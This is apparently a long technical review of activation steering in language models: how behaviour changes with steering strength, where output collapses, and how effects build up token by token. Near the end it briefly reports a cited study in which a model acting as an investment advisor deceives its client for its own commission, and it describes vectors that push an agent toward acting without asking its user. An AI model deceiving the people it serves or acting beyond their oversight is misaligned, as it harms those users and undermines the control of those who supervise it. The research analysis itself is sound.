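Steering also makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. A common measure of this is cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability the model gives to the actual next token. In the simple model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, steering with a small strength α raises cross-entropy by about ½Vα², where V is the variance of M over the possible next tokens, averaged over prompts. The increase is quadratic because a perfectly trained model sits at the minimum of its cross-entropy, where the slope is zero. The shift in log-odds is proportional to α when α is small, so halving α roughly halves the shift and cuts the increase in cross-entropy to a quarter.

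At high strengths, the simple model ends with all the probability on the tokens with the largest M. A real transformer differs because it normalizes the residual stream, rescaling it to a standard size before each layer and before computing the final scores. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as α grows, the steering vector dominates the stream, and the scores approach those the normalized steering vector would produce by itself. The output then no longer depends on the prompt, and the cross-entropy levels off.

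This limit would explain why the probability of the persona's answer went back to 50%, even after many examples, when Bigelow and colleagues steered with strengths beyond the fitted range. If a model gives "Yes" the same probability on every question, and "Yes" is the persona's answer to exactly half of them, the persona's answer has an average probability of 50%, however likely "Yes" is.

### Tests on eleven models

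Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked their predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen3 8B. They steered toward twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying and medicine. They built most of the vectors from 500 texts on each side, although ten on each side were enough to reproduce the main patterns.

The predictions about single tokens and cross-entropy matched the results best. When the researchers steered middle layers, the probabilities of most tracked tokens rose and then fell as strength increased, while a few kept rising. At strength 200, the most likely next tokens under "evil" steering included "horrifying", "terror" and "murderous". Cross-entropy, measured on a million tokens of web text, formed a U-shaped curve around zero strength in every model and flattened at high strengths.

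The evidence was weaker for the S-curve for concepts in generated text, a prediction they call only partially verified. Curves for lying were messier than those for joy, steering at early layers gave erratic results, and Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models. Some curves dipped because punctuation marks became the most likely tokens and the text degenerated, and others dipped because the judge accepted loosely related words. The proposed mechanism comes from the simple model, where the tokens with the largest M dominate at high strength. In real models this was true at the last layer but generally not at the intermediate layers that people usually steer, so the S-shape there needs some further explanation.

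### Where the straight line bends

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measured the log-odds at higher strengths in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They wrote two complete answers to each question, one showing the target concept and one showing its opposite, and compared the log-probabilities the steered model gave each. The log-odds rose in a nearly straight line at small strengths, then the line bent and finally flattened. The pattern was similar for psychopathy, power-seeking and a set of ten other concepts. It also appeared when they changed the model's weights gradually instead of adding a vector.

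They attribute the bend to activations that leave the region the model learned to handle in training. To describe it, they multiply the linear part of the formula by a decay factor D:

log-odds = (a·m + c)·D(m) + b

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−q)

Close to m₀, the factor is about 1, so the curve is nearly straight. Far from m₀, the factor shrinks in proportion to m^(−2q), while a·m keeps growing. Their product levels off if q is ½, falls if q is larger, and keeps rising, but more and more slowly, if q is smaller.

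This formula accounted for more than 95% of the variation in most settings. But m₀, L and q take separate values for positive and negative strengths, so a single curve has nine constants. A close fit with that many constants is weak evidence for the explanation behind the formula. There is stronger support for the finding that the response is linear only over a limited range of strengths. The effect of steering can also be small even when the formula fits well. A difference-of-means vector for psychopathy gave an R² of 0.97 in Gemma, but steering with it raised accuracy on the psychopathy questions only from 50% to 53%.

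Xu and colleagues also measured the total probability of the two written answers, as a sign of whether the model could still do the task. This total usually peaked near zero strength, but slight steering sometimes raised it. So the perfectly trained model in the theory performs best at exactly zero strength, but a real model can depart from this on a particular kind of text.

### Moving a fitted curve to another setting

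In the formula of Bigelow and colleagues, changing the examples only adds a constant to the log-odds. The response curve should then slide sideways and keep its shape. Pinto's comparison of ordinary chat with tool-using agents tests something close to this. The midpoints for vectors that induce the behavior were:

| Model | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint as an agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.84 | 5.85 | +21% |
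| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0 | 20.6 | −37% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2,320 | 1,434 | −38% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.8 | 17.5 | no clear change |

The units of strength differ from model to model, so only the numbers within a row are comparable.

Pinto then tested whether the agent curve was closer to a shifted copy of the chat curve or a vertically stretched one. The shifted copy fitted better in all five cases compared. But in three of them the shift at the 25% level of the response differed from the shift at the 75% level, so the shape had changed too. By a standard criterion for comparing fits, another S-shaped function did better than the logistic function in four of the five cases.

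A sideways shift between the curves makes comparisons at a single strength misleading. In Qwen2.5-7B, the effect on the agent ranged from about ten times the effect in chat to 0.84 times, depending on the strength. The agent looks far more sensitive at a strength where its curve has begun to rise and the chat curve has not. Near the top of both curves, the difference almost disappears. Someone who tested only one strength could report either that the agent set-up amplifies steering or that it weakens it.

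### Examples in the prompt and text the model writes

The smooth growth with N in the persona experiments is not evidence that a steered behavior builds up as a model writes. N counts the exchanges that Bigelow and colleagues placed in the prompt, each with the persona's answer already filled in. They measure the probability of only the next word, so the model's own writing never adds to the evidence in its context. Xu and colleagues score longer answers, but they wrote those answers in advance, and the model receives each word of the fixed text regardless of what it would have generated. Taimeskhanov and colleagues let models write freely, but they give each completion a single label, which does not record when the concept appeared.

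Replacing the number of examples in the formula with the number of generated tokens would create a new hypothesis, which needs assumptions that the persona sweeps did not. The examples in those sweeps all support the persona, whereas a model's own text can include words that count against it. The experimenters could also set the strength and the number of examples separately, but in generated text the strength affects which words appear, and those words affect the rest of the answer.

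## Finding where a strength sweep starts to work and where it breaks down

Steering is useful only at strengths between onset, where the behavior first appears in the output, and collapse, where the text breaks down into repetition or nonsense. The S-curve formulas have a midpoint but no true onset, because even the weakest steering raises the log-odds of the behavior. In some experiments, however, weak steering has almost no effect.

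The strength at which steering starts to work and the strength at which it breaks down both vary. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), experimenters boosted one internal feature of a model at a time, and a judge scored each answer out of 100. Low boosts had little effect, and high boosts produced nonsense. The boost that brought the average score down to 30 varied so much between features that the experimenters calibrated it separately for each one. At these boosts, most answers were either on topic or completely derailed, so the average of 30 came from a mix of the two.

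The usable range of strengths also differs between models. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) reports how often steered models produced degenerate output, with 20% as the limit. Llama 3.1 8B stayed under the limit at strengths from −2.5 to 2.5. At strength 6, its rate of degenerate output was between 18% and 26%, depending on the defense around the model, and at strengths of 20 and above it broke down completely. Qwen 2.5 and Phi-3.5 Mini stayed under the limit throughout the sweep.

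### Strength as an angle

Raw strengths are hard to compare because steering vectors and residual streams differ in length. Liu's control-window account uses an angle instead of strength, and it covers pushes along the output direction of a single neuron. Each neuron in a feed-forward layer adds a multiple of one fixed vector v to the residual stream r, so an experimenter can imitate a more active neuron by adding t·v to r.

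Later layers normalize the stream before they read it, which keeps its direction and discards its length. A push therefore changes what they read by turning the stream. In a space with thousands of dimensions, r and v are usually almost perpendicular, so r, t·v and their sum form a right triangle. Let g be the length of the push relative to the stream:

g = t·|v| / |r|

The angle θ between the new stream and v then satisfies

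cos θ = g / √(1 + g²)

| g | cos θ | Turn away from the original direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 6° |
| 0.31 | 0.30 | 17° |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 27° |
| 1 | 0.71 | 45° |
| 1.5 | 0.83 | 56° |
| 3 | 0.95 | 72° |

The same formula, solved for g, converts a cosine back into a push: g = cos θ / √(1 − cos² θ). An onset at a cosine of 0.3 corresponds to g = 0.3/√0.91, which means the push is about 0.31 times as long as the stream. Collapse at g = 1.5 corresponds to a cosine of 1.5/√3.25, or about 0.83. Adding Jones's original difference of means once gives g = 0.043, which turns the stream by about 2.5° if the two are perpendicular.

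Liu measured the angle in six models, and it matched the formula to two decimal places. This confirms that the neuron directions are nearly perpendicular to the stream, but the formula is just trigonometry and does not predict when behavior changes.

The account also understates the effect of length. Later layers read a normalized residual stream but add their outputs to the unnormalized one, so a longer stream dilutes what they add. Taimeskhanov and colleagues rely on this to prove that extreme steering makes the output independent of the prompt, since the later layers' contributions stay bounded while the steering vector keeps growing.

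According to the control-window account, a neuron can control a behavior coherently if its onset cosine is lower than its collapse cosine. Liu calls this a law but concedes that it is close to a definition. Its empirical content is how accurately one can predict both cosines before steering.

### A neuron that turns addition into multiplication

The clearest example is a neuron in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. Given "3 + 4 =", the steered model writes "3 × 4 = 12". A program can check such answers exactly, so the test needs no judge. The model kept adding under small pushes, switched to multiplying at a cosine of about 0.3, and began to break down at about 0.75. Two other neurons had similar windows:

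| Change in behavior | Model | Onset (cos θ) | Collapse (cos θ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition to multiplication | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3–0.4 | 0.84 |
| Addition to multiplication | Qwen3.5-2B | 0.31 | 0.84 |
| English to Chinese | Qwen3-4B | 0.32 | 0.84 |

In terms of g, these windows run from about 0.3 to 1.55, a fivefold range of strength. The onset depends on the behavior and on how many tokens the experimenter lets the model write. It was near 0.6 for a neuron in Qwen3.5-2B that makes the model call every simple sum "mathematically impossible".

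As a control, Liu pushed along ten random neurons from the arithmetic neuron's layer, and the model kept adding correctly with each one. Pushing along the arithmetic neuron made the model multiply instead, even when the prompt contained worked examples of addition.

However, these neurons were selected because steering them worked. Liu also scanned 1,200 neurons for one that would make a model answer in JSON, a structured data format, and 1,200 for one that would reverse the order of a sorted list, but found neither. In a follow-up to the sorting test, pushes mostly scrambled the lists instead of reversing them. The highest rate of descending lists in the original scan was 17%, and it came from the two lists out of twelve that happened to start with their largest number. Without checking which lists these were, Liu could have mistaken general disruption for a steered behavior.

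### What sets the collapse edge

To study collapse separately from behavior, Liu pushed along 24 random neurons in each of six models. The measure of collapse was the share of word pairs in the output that are distinct, which falls when text repeats itself. The average collapse points were:

| Model | g at collapse | cos θ at collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.37 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.43 | 0.82 |
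| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.46 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.62 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.65 | 0.86 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.31 | 0.30 |

Phi-3.5-mini and Mistral-7B collapsed at 1.38 and 1.79. Gemma-3 was the exception, and Liu attributes its fragility to the shape of its residual stream. Nearly all the stream's length lies along a single dimension, so a push that is short compared with the whole stream can still overwhelm the dimensions used for most of the model's computation. This explanation fits Gemma-3 but doesn't predict the other models' relative robustness well. Phi-3.5-mini also has a concentrated stream, with about five effective dimensions, yet was as robust as the Qwen models.

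The cosine at which random neuron directions make a model collapse is probably not a limit for every direction. In Gemma-3, that collapse came at about the same cosine at which the arithmetic neurons took effect in other models. If the same limit applied to every direction, there would be almost no room to steer Gemma-3. But Bigelow and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B with differences of means, and Pinto steered Gemma-3-12B the same way.

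The collapse point also varied between neurons. In Llama, its standard deviation was 29% of the mean. Liu then predicted the collapse cosine for fifteen new neurons in five models before steering with them. The predictions used the models' weights, one pass over ordinary text and an average for the model family. The mean absolute error was 0.14 overall and about 0.07 for neurons in the first 80% of the layers.

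That error in the cosine means a larger error in strength, because the cosine barely rises at high strengths. If the forecast is 0.82 and the true value is 0.68, the corresponding values of g are 1.43 and 0.93, so someone who relied on the forecast would steer more than 50% too strongly. Liu also forecast whether each neuron would change the behavior before the text collapsed. Eleven of the fifteen forecasts were right, but always guessing "yes" would have gotten ten right.

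Because these forecasts are so rough, experimenters still have to measure the strength at which the output collapses. Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend finding that strength first, then searching only below it for the strength that brings out the concept most while keeping the loss of quality within a fixed limit.

A single limit on the model's uncertainty about the next token would miss one of two kinds of collapse. Some pushes make the model repeat one word, with very little uncertainty, while others produce a scramble, with a great deal of it. Counting distinct word pairs catches both, but it fails for Chinese, which has no spaces between words, so Liu counted distinct characters there. Near collapse, the English-to-Chinese neuron still made the model produce Chinese characters, and a language detector alone would have scored the repetition as a success. Fluent text that has drifted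 off the task passes all of these checks.

### Sweeps that rise and fall

The response between the two edges is not always S-shaped. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, steered Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, here about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters. Yap built five vectors from classifiers trained to detect traits such as autonomy, and tested them on 50 tasks in which the model could ask the user a question or use tools such as web search and code execution. The averages per task for two of the vectors, added at every token, were:

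| Vector | Strength | Questions to the user | Other tool calls | Tasks with no calls of either kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.04 | 0.30 | 38% |
| Autonomy | 1 | 1.46 | 0.88 | 22% |
| Autonomy | 2 | 0.12 | 2.10 | 30% |
| Autonomy | 3 | 0.02 | 1.92 | 36% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Tool use | 1 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 52% |
| Tool use | 2 | 0.34 | 1.48 | 58% |
| Tool use | 3 | 0.26 | 4.00 | 26% |

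Yap distinguishes three types of response. Autonomy and deference followed an inverted U, in which independent action increased and then vanished as the model collapsed. Tool use went through what Yap calls a phase transition. Under moderate steering the model more often failed to act, and under stronger steering it shifted to a new pattern, with web searches making up 88% of its calls. The vectors for persistence and risk calibration only suppressed behavior. The model asked fewer questions but did not replace them with other actions.

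With the autonomy vector at strength 5, the model stopped making calls of either kind. This collapse is clear only because Yap counted both kinds. Someone who defined autonomy as not asking the user would have given the model a perfect score.

The evidence for a phase transition is weaker. Other tool calls rose two- to threefold at each step, from 0.30 to 0.72, 1.48 and 4.00. Only the share of tasks with no calls went up and then down, and that share is an imperfect sign of collapse because the unsteered model already made no calls in 38% of tasks. Fifty tasks and three nonzero strengths are too few to tell whether the model switched abruptly between strengths 2 and 3 or changed continuously.

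The push length at which this model collapsed also depended on direction. The tool-use vector at strength 3 added a push of length 72, and the model still made calls in 74% of tasks. The autonomy vector, applied one layer later, caused complete collapse with a push of length 53. Length alone would therefore wrongly predict that the tool-use vector was the more disruptive of the two.

Comparing these pushes with the collapse points for single neurons requires g, but the published units are ambiguous. Yap gives the tool-use push at strength 3 as 12.8 times the "RMS norm" of the stream. If "RMS norm" means the typical size of one coordinate, the whole stream is √2,048 (about 45) times longer, and g is 0.28. If it means the typical length of the whole stream, g is 12.8, far beyond any collapse point in the neuron tests.

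### Preference and usable output

A sweep can keep moving the model's preference in the intended direction after the output has become useless. Xu and colleagues separate the two effects with their pairs of written answers. Preference is the log-odds of the answer with the concept against its opposite, and utility is the log-odds that the model gives either of the two instead of anything else. In this invented example, steering moves both:

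| Steering | Answer with the concept | Opposite answer | Preference (log-odds) | Either answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 8% | −1.4 | 10% |
| Moderate | 7% | 3% | +0.8 | 10% |
| Strong | 0.08% | 0.02% | +1.4 | 0.1% |

Strong steering gives the best preference between the two answers, but the model almost never produces either one. The ratio of their probabilities measures preference separately from how often the model produces either answer, because lowering both probabilities by the same factor leaves the ratio unchanged.

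Xu and colleagues explain the trade-off with the same decay factor that bends their preference curve as activations leave the familiar region. Steering along a concept adds to preference but not to utility, so they model utility as decay alone. The utility curve fitted closely, with an R² of at least 0.96 in every setting, but it has several free constants. Low utility is an ambiguous sign of collapse, because the model may have started writing nonsense or may have found a third, equally sensible answer.

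The trade-off depends on the vector as well as the strength. Xu and colleagues trained a vector to favor the concept while keeping both answers probable. On ten concepts in Gemma-2-9B, this vector scored 1.85 out of 2 for showing the concept, compared with 1.16 for a difference-of-means vector. Its combined score, which also counts fluency and following the instruction, was 1.65, compared with 1.06 for the difference of means.

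### Basins that pull activations back

Leaving the familiar region may explain collapse, and something inside that region may explain why small pushes do so little. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) turned the residual stream at layer 2 toward various directions while keeping its length constant, then measured how far this moved the stream at the second-to-last layer. In six models, small turns barely moved it (an "activation plateau"), while larger turns moved it substantially more.

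They also tested whether the layers respond differently to meaningful and arbitrary directions by turning the stream toward two directions at once and fitting an exponent p. The exponent is 2 if only the total size of the turn matters, and larger if the model responds more to each direction alone than to a mixture. The average was 2.42 for differences of means and 2.05 for differences between randomly paired texts, so the layers favor meaningful directions, but only slightly. With p = 2.42, an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a push only about 6% larger than either direction alone.

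Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, mapped the same kind of resistance in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. They rotated an activation in a circle, keeping its length constant, then passed each point through a few layers and measured how much the output changed per degree. Activations from real text lay in what they call basins, regions where the layers squeeze nearby states together and the output changes slowly. Between basins, the output changed faster. Artificial activations with matching statistics generally shared one basin rather than each having its own. When inserted into Llama, these artificial activations tended to shrink over the first few layers, whereas activations from real text grow moderately at each layer. After more layers, their growth approached the natural rate, which suggests that the layers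 were moving them toward more natural states.

On this view, steering works by carrying an activation across the fast region into another basin. Finlayson and colleagues tested the idea by steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese at layer 16. Activations from English, Chinese and Greek text fell into three separate basins, with English the largest. The researchers then chose a strength for each token that would land its activation at the slowest point of the next basin. They compared this with fixed strengths on 10,000 English tokens from Wikipedia and 10,000 from other web pages. The most likely next token was Chinese in these shares of cases:

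| Choice of strength | Wikipedia | Other web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Plain difference between the two averages | 59.2% | 58.6% |
| One fixed strength, tuned on Wikipedia | 68.1% | 74.8% |
| Aimed at the basin | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| Best strength for each token | 79.1% | 82.4% |

Aiming at the basin beat the tuned strength by one point on Wikipedia and three on other pages. It needed tuning only in the rare cases where it found no basin. This supports a link between basins and output. But using the best strength for each token did much better, particularly on Wikipedia, so the slowest point of a basin is often not the best target.

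These basins also differ from the two stable states that produce hysteresis, because a basin describes how layers transform an activation within one pass through the model. The next token gets a new pass, so a basin by itself does not keep a behavior on after steering stops.

### Flat responses and straight lines

In the persona sweeps, log-odds rose steadily from zero strength, which conflicts with the idea of basins and plateaus. We can predict the effect of strong steering from the effect of weak steering if the rise is steady, but not if the model's layers first undo weak steering.

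Liu tested such forecasts directly, with pushes too weak to change the output. The response was flat. In Qwen2.5-3B, it averaged 0.16 for neurons that controlled the behavior at higher strengths and 0.13 for random neurons in the same layers, so the responses to small pushes did not distinguish the two groups. This test used neurons tied to a safety behavior, not the arithmetic neuron, and Liu leaves open whether a different readout would have worked.

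One explanation is the direction of the push. A vector can point along the readout, the direction that later layers translate into the behavior, or across it. Writing c for cos θ, the log-odds at small pushes are roughly

log-odds = M₀ + a·c + ½b·c²

where M₀ is the starting value, a the initial slope and b the curvature. A push along the readout has a large a. A push across it has an a near zero, so the squared term has to do the work. In this invented example, both pushes reach even odds at a cosine of 0.4:

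| cos θ | Along the readout (a = 10, b = 0) | Across the readout (a = 0, b = 50) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −4 |
| 0.1 | −3 | −3.75 |
| 0.2 | −2 | −3 |
| 0.3 | −1 | −1.75 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who measured the second push only up to 0.1 and extrapolated in a straight line would expect even odds at a cosine of 1.6, which is impossible because a cosine can't exceed 1. The arithmetic neuron fits this pattern, with the lowest initial slope of 61 neurons, close to zero, and the highest curvature. But when Liu used curvature to predict onsets, the predictions were often far too high. In a separate scan, most neurons with high curvature had no control over arithmetic. Direction can explain why a response starts flat, but it does not predict where the onset will be.

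The type of vector probably matters for the same reason. A difference of means comes from many examples of a behavior, so it is likely to contain some of the readout direction, while a single neuron's output may not. However, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found plateaus for differences of means too. They pushed at layer 2 and measured near the end of the model, and plateaus become more pronounced with more layers in between. The persona sweeps used steering at layers 12 to 20, which left fewer layers to undo the push. Their results were also averaged over many prompts, which would smooth out onsets that differ from prompt to prompt.

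The arithmetic result depends partly on whether it is measured with judged text or log-odds. Liu compared the log-probabilities of the complete product and sum answers without letting the model write freely. As steering grew stronger, the log-odds of the product rose from −3.5 to a peak of about −0.4, equivalent to going from 3% to 40% in a choice between the two. These log-odds never reached zero, yet in free text the model switched to multiplication at a cosine of about 0.3. The comparison is biased against multiplication because the product answers are longer, but it shows that the preference was already shifting toward multiplication while the text still showed only addition.

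This cannot be the whole explanation, because for the English-to-Chinese neuron, even the first token's log-odds did not rise in a straight line. The difference between the Chinese and English scores barely moved at first, then rose steeply and crossed zero at a cosine of about 0.25, close to where the text changed.

Direction and depth are therefore the most likely reasons for the conflict. Judging the generated text probably also makes some onsets look sharper than they are. A direct test would push along a difference of means and along a single neuron at one layer of one model, with matched values of g, and record the log-odds for each prompt. If only the neuron's curve starts flat, the direction of the push is the main cause. If both curves do, the later layers are probably correcting small pushes of either kind.

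## Following the effect token by token while steering stays on

An experimenter can find out when a steered behavior appears by fixing the steering strength, steering every generated token, and following each response as the model writes it. Within a single response, the behavior should develop differently if it builds up gradually than if the model suddenly commits to it.

### Leaky integration

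Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, write gradual build-up as an equation for alignment, the component of the residual stream along the steering direction. They measure alignment in standard deviations from its typical value:

s(t+1) = φ·s(t) + (1 − φ)·β₀ + g·m(t) + noise

Here s(t) is the alignment at token t, β₀ is the level where it settles without steering, and m(t) is 1 if the experimenter steers token t and 0 otherwise. The persistence φ is the share of any deviation from β₀ that carries over to the next token. The gain g is the amount that steering one token adds to the next token's alignment. Liu also uses g for the relative push length in the control-window account, which is a different quantity. The integration is leaky because earlier contributions decay as new ones arrive.

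If steering starts with the first token and never stops, the average shift after t tokens is

shift(t) = g/(1 − φ) · (1 − φᵗ)

With illustrative values of φ = 0.9 and g = 0.2, the shift starts at 0.2 and levels off at 2. It reaches half its final value after about seven tokens and 90% after 22. The equation has no threshold in token count or steering strength, since doubling g doubles the shift at every token. The speed depends only on φ. At φ = 0.99, the shift would take 69 tokens to reach half its final value.

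Eshraghi and colleagues assume the equation to prove that an automatic controller, which reads the alignment and decides which tokens to steer, remains stable. They do not estimate φ or g for any model, so their work does not show that real models follow the equation.

*VERS* (2026) steered a reasoning model only at paragraph breaks, about 36 times per answer, in answers limited to 6,144 tokens. The effect did not fade over the answer, and the edits did not seem to accumulate. The paper suggests this may be because the edits were far apart, since paragraph breaks make up only 3–5% of tokens. The leaky equation is consistent with that explanation, because with φ = 0.9 and a break every 20 to 33 tokens, only 3% to 12% of one edit would remain at the next.

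A second, more direct measurement in *VERS* found that steering changed the probability of the tokens right after a steered break by a median factor of 793. Steering could affect all other tokens only through the vectors that the model had stored for attention, and the probabilities of those tokens changed very little. In this set-up, any lasting effect probably comes through the words the model has written. Zhu and Zhu leave open whether brief steering has its effect through the words or the stored vectors.

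### Choosing tokens on a fixed budget

In the leaky equation, it hardly matters which tokens the experimenter steers. With the values above, steering one token adds 0.2 to the next token's alignment, 0.18 to the one after, and so on, for a total of 2. Steering a token near the end adds less because the response ends before the full effect accumulates.

Eshraghi and colleagues tested whether it matters which tokens are steered. They steered Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B toward fear, toward sadness or away from toxicity, and scored up to 128 tokens of output with a classifier. They built the directions with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features that people can often interpret. Each rule for choosing tokens could steer the same share of them. One rule chose at random, two chose tokens where the model was uncertain, and one chose the tokens with the lowest alignment.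 Another combined the current alignment with an average over roughly the last five tokens, so it steered more when alignment had been low for a while.

At the smallest budgets, the two rules that read the alignment produced two to three times the shift of the random and uncertainty-based rules. With about half of the tokens steered, the rule with memory achieved 89–92% of the effect of steering every token toward fear or sadness. A separate test on Gemma compared versions of this rule, again with half of the tokens steered:

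| Information the rule uses | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| None (constant chance) | 0.12 |
| Recent average only | 0.15 |
| Current token only | 0.21 |
| Both | 0.24 |

The current token matters most, and the memory adds little, given standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.03.

Eshraghi and colleagues conclude that the effect of a push varies from token to token, because if the effects were equal, every choice of tokens to push would give the same average. But the classifier could also explain part of the advantage. If its score levels off once a passage is clearly fearful, further pushes there add little to the score, even if they move the alignment as much as before. Pushing half of the tokens gives about 90% of the effect, which also suggests a ceiling, since the linear equation predicts half of the effect for a random half of the tokens.

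Some of this ceiling comes from the set-up. The experimenters capped the component along the steering direction at 40, and the push toward fear in Gemma was 30, so a token whose component was already above about 10 could not receive the full push.

*A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), an earlier paper from the same group, tested only random choices of which tokens to steer. Steering a random fraction of tokens recovered most of the full effect, and the best strength rose as the fraction fell. That fits integration, in which the effect adds up across steered tokens, so steering fewer of them takes more strength at each one to reach the same total.

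The damage to the text also grew gradually. Eshraghi and colleagues steered Gemma away from toxicity while it followed ordinary instructions, and measured perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text. Perplexity was 23.0 without steering. When they steered randomly chosen tokens, it rose to 25.6 with 20% of tokens steered, 30.2 with 50% and 39.9 with 80%. It reached 41.2 with every token steered.

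### Integration that ends in a flip

*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy model of a legal drafting assistant to work through an example in which build-up across tokens flips the output under greedy decoding. The example involves no steering.

The toy has a single attention head and four types of token: neutral facts (A), sound legal argument (B), an unusual legal question (C) and fabricated law (D). Each type is a fixed vector. At every step the head averages the vectors of all tokens so far, giving more weight to those similar to the latest token. It then writes the type whose vector has the largest dot product with that average. From the prompt ACCA, the scores develop as follows:

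| Token | Score of A | Score of B | Type written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1331 | 0.1122 | A |
| 6 | 0.1589 | 0.1581 | A |
| 7 | 0.1754 | 0.1874 | B |

The scores converge over tokens 5 and 6, and the written type changes at token 7. Someone recording the scores could therefore predict the change, which the text alone would not reveal in advance.

The toy model has no steering, but we can simulate it by adding a constant to the first component of the average. A constant of 0.01 raises B's score by 0.004 more than A's, which is enough to make the flip happen earlier, at token 6. Making it happen at token 5 requires a constant of about 0.053. Stronger steering should therefore make the behavior appear earlier in this kind of system.

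The toy model then outputs B (sound argument) six times and switches to D (fabrication) at token 13, when D scores 0.477 and B scores 0.472. The chosen vectors make this second switch inevitable after a long enough run of B. D's dot product with B is 0.72, while B's dot product with itself is 0.64, so each B token in the context raises D's score more than B's.

Restrepo and colleagues say the unusual question pulls the text toward fabrication, but by their own numbers it does the opposite. The C tokens lower D's score more than B's, which delays the flip. The paper's formula for the tipping point leaves out the C tokens and puts the flip after four B tokens instead of six. The paper calls its toy model an intentional simplification. The model shows that integration can end in a flip, but not that real models fabricate for this reason.

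### Random commitment

A response can also switch without any build-up, as in the earlier example where each token had a fixed chance of switching the response permanently. If that chance is 0.5%, the share of responses that have switched after t tokens is 1 − 0.995ᵗ, which is 22% at token 50, 39% at token 100 and 63% at token 200.

A leaky integrator with φ = 0.995 produces exactly the same curve, because its shift at token t is 1 − 0.995ᵗ times the final value. At token 200, every response under leaky integration has about 63% of the full shift, apart from noise, whereas under random commitment about 63% of responses have the full shift and the rest have none.

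The accounts also differ in when flips occur. If each token has a 0.5% chance of causing a flip, a tenth of the responses flip by token 21, and another tenth still have not flipped by token 459. A greedy integrator always flips at the same token for a given prompt.

| Observation | Leaky integration | Build-up to a flip | Random commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of one response | Changes by degrees | Jumps once | Jumps once |
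| Scores before a jump | No jump | The alternatives draw level | No trend |
| Repeated runs of one prompt | Similar course | Similar timing | Widely spread timing |

### Critical windows

*Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) tests for commitment by cutting a finished text at some point, having the model regenerate the rest many times, and counting how often a feature of the original returns. If a story about a cat is cut before the animal is first mentioned, the new version may be about a dog, but if the cut comes after that mention, the new version will nearly always be about a cat. The critical window is the stretch of text over which the feature becomes settled.

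To define the window exactly, Li and colleagues divide possible texts into groups, such as cat stories within the larger group of pet stories. They compare groups by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The window opens at the last cut where the beginnings of cat stories are within a small distance ε of the beginnings of pet stories in general. It closes at the first cut where the beginnings of cat stories are at least 1 − ε² away from the beginnings of all other texts.

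Their main theorem covers cuts made before the window opens. If pet stories are already at least 1 − ε² away from everything else, rewriting a cat story from such a cut gives the distribution of pet stories, with an error of at most

ε · (1 + max(1, W)/√2)

where W is the total probability of the texts outside the larger group divided by that of the texts inside it. For ε = 0.05 and W = 1, the error is at most 0.085. The theorem does not require the window to be short. That depends on how quickly the text reveals which group it belongs to.

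One of their examples shows that a critical window can come from integration, the accumulation of evidence over many steps. They model problem-solving as a walk in which a strong solver steps forward with probability 0.5 + Δ and a weak solver with probability 0.5 − Δ. Each step moves the log-odds between "strong" and "weak" up or down by a fixed amount. The window closes after about ln(2/ε²)/(2Δ²) steps, however long the walk is. For ε = 0.01, that is 495 steps if Δ = 0.1 and 124 steps if Δ = 0.2. The window is narrow compared with a very long walk, even though no single step decides the outcome.

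Li and colleagues then tested real models without steering. When Llama 3.1 8B filled in sentences such as "The (Pirate/Ninja) jumped across the ship", the chance of getting the same answers again rose sharply exactly where the model had written each chosen word. They also took 400 questions from each of seven benchmarks, cut each response at different points, and had the model rewrite the rest 100 times from each cut. They counted a critical window whenever the chance of reaching the same answer rose by more than 0.5 between neighboring cuts. On MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, critical windows appeared in 42.2% of responses from Llama 3.1 8B, 30.2% from Phi-3 and 16.6% from Qwen 2.5 7B.

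The remaining responses did not necessarily change gradually. If the model starts with a better than even chance of reaching its answer, that chance cannot later rise by more than 0.5. Also, because the cuts were spaced a fraction of the response apart, some of the jumps may have built up over many tokens.

*The Point of No Return* (2026) traces models' decisions about whether to deceive someone to single sentences in their reasoning. In one example, a model acting as an investment advisor wavers between its client's interest and its own commission. It concludes that "the advisor should recommend Option 2", which pays the higher commission, and then justifies that choice.

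The same test would work for steering if the experimenter kept the steering on during every rewrite. The chance of getting the steered behavior again should jump at one token under random commitment, but rise over many tokens under integration.

### How soon a steered behavior appears

Liu measured onset times for two of the neurons described earlier. Liu defines onset as the smallest number of generated tokens within which at least half of the prompts show the behavior. For the neuron that makes Qwen3-4B answer in Chinese, onset fell from 96 tokens to 1 as the control coordinate cos θ rose from 0.20 to 0.28. Under random commitment, each onset time implies a chance of switching per token:

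| Steering strength | Onset (tokens) | Implied chance per token | Log-odds of that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest (cos θ = 0.20) | 96 | 0.7% | −4.9 |
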